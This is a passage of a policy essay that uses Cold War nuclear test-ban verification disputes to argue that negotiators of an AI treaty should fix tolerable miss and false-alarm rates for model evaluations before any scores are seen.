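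The 1963 dispute over three or seven inspections a year was a judgement of this kind. Daley observes that neither number came from a seismologist. Governments chose them according to how much uncertainty they would accept. An AI treaty could face almost the same dispute. If twenty models a year had average results of 10 hours, single tests would flag about six of them. A quota of seven retests would usually cover these flags, but three would not. Halving the standard error would reduce the flags to about three. Better instruments had a similar effect on nuclear monitoring. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reports that better seismic data made explosions much easier to tell from earthquakes, and that fewer than about one problem event a year remained, few enough to make on-site inspections feasible.

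Better instruments do not necessarily end disputes over verification. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was a political choice. Van der Vink and Paine recount that the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100, before the defence secretary insisted on 150. Seismologists could have monitored any of the three. In 1974, officials accepted an uncertainty of a factor of two. By the late 1980s they wanted a factor of 1.3, and many people thought this was because a newly favoured measuring system could achieve it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes how the Reagan administration replaced the requirement of "adequate" verification with a stricter one of "effective" verification.

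The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reports sceptics' argument that a factor-of-two uncertainty made the limit basically unverifiable. Van der Vink and Paine reply that opponents misrepresented the uncertainty so that testing could continue. Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned on nuclear testing, so their account is not neutral, but the Office of Technology Assessment also found the official presentation of the error misleading.

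The political scientist Nancy Gallagher traced these disputes from the Eisenhower to the Clinton administrations and found that the assumptions behind American verification policy shaped domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement. Daley concludes from her history that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions but doesn't determine which one to adopt. Governments negotiating an AI threshold should therefore write down, before they see any scores, the miss rate and false-alarm rate they will tolerate. A later government could still demand stricter rates, but it would have to admit that it was changing the agreement and couldn't claim to have discovered something about the tests.
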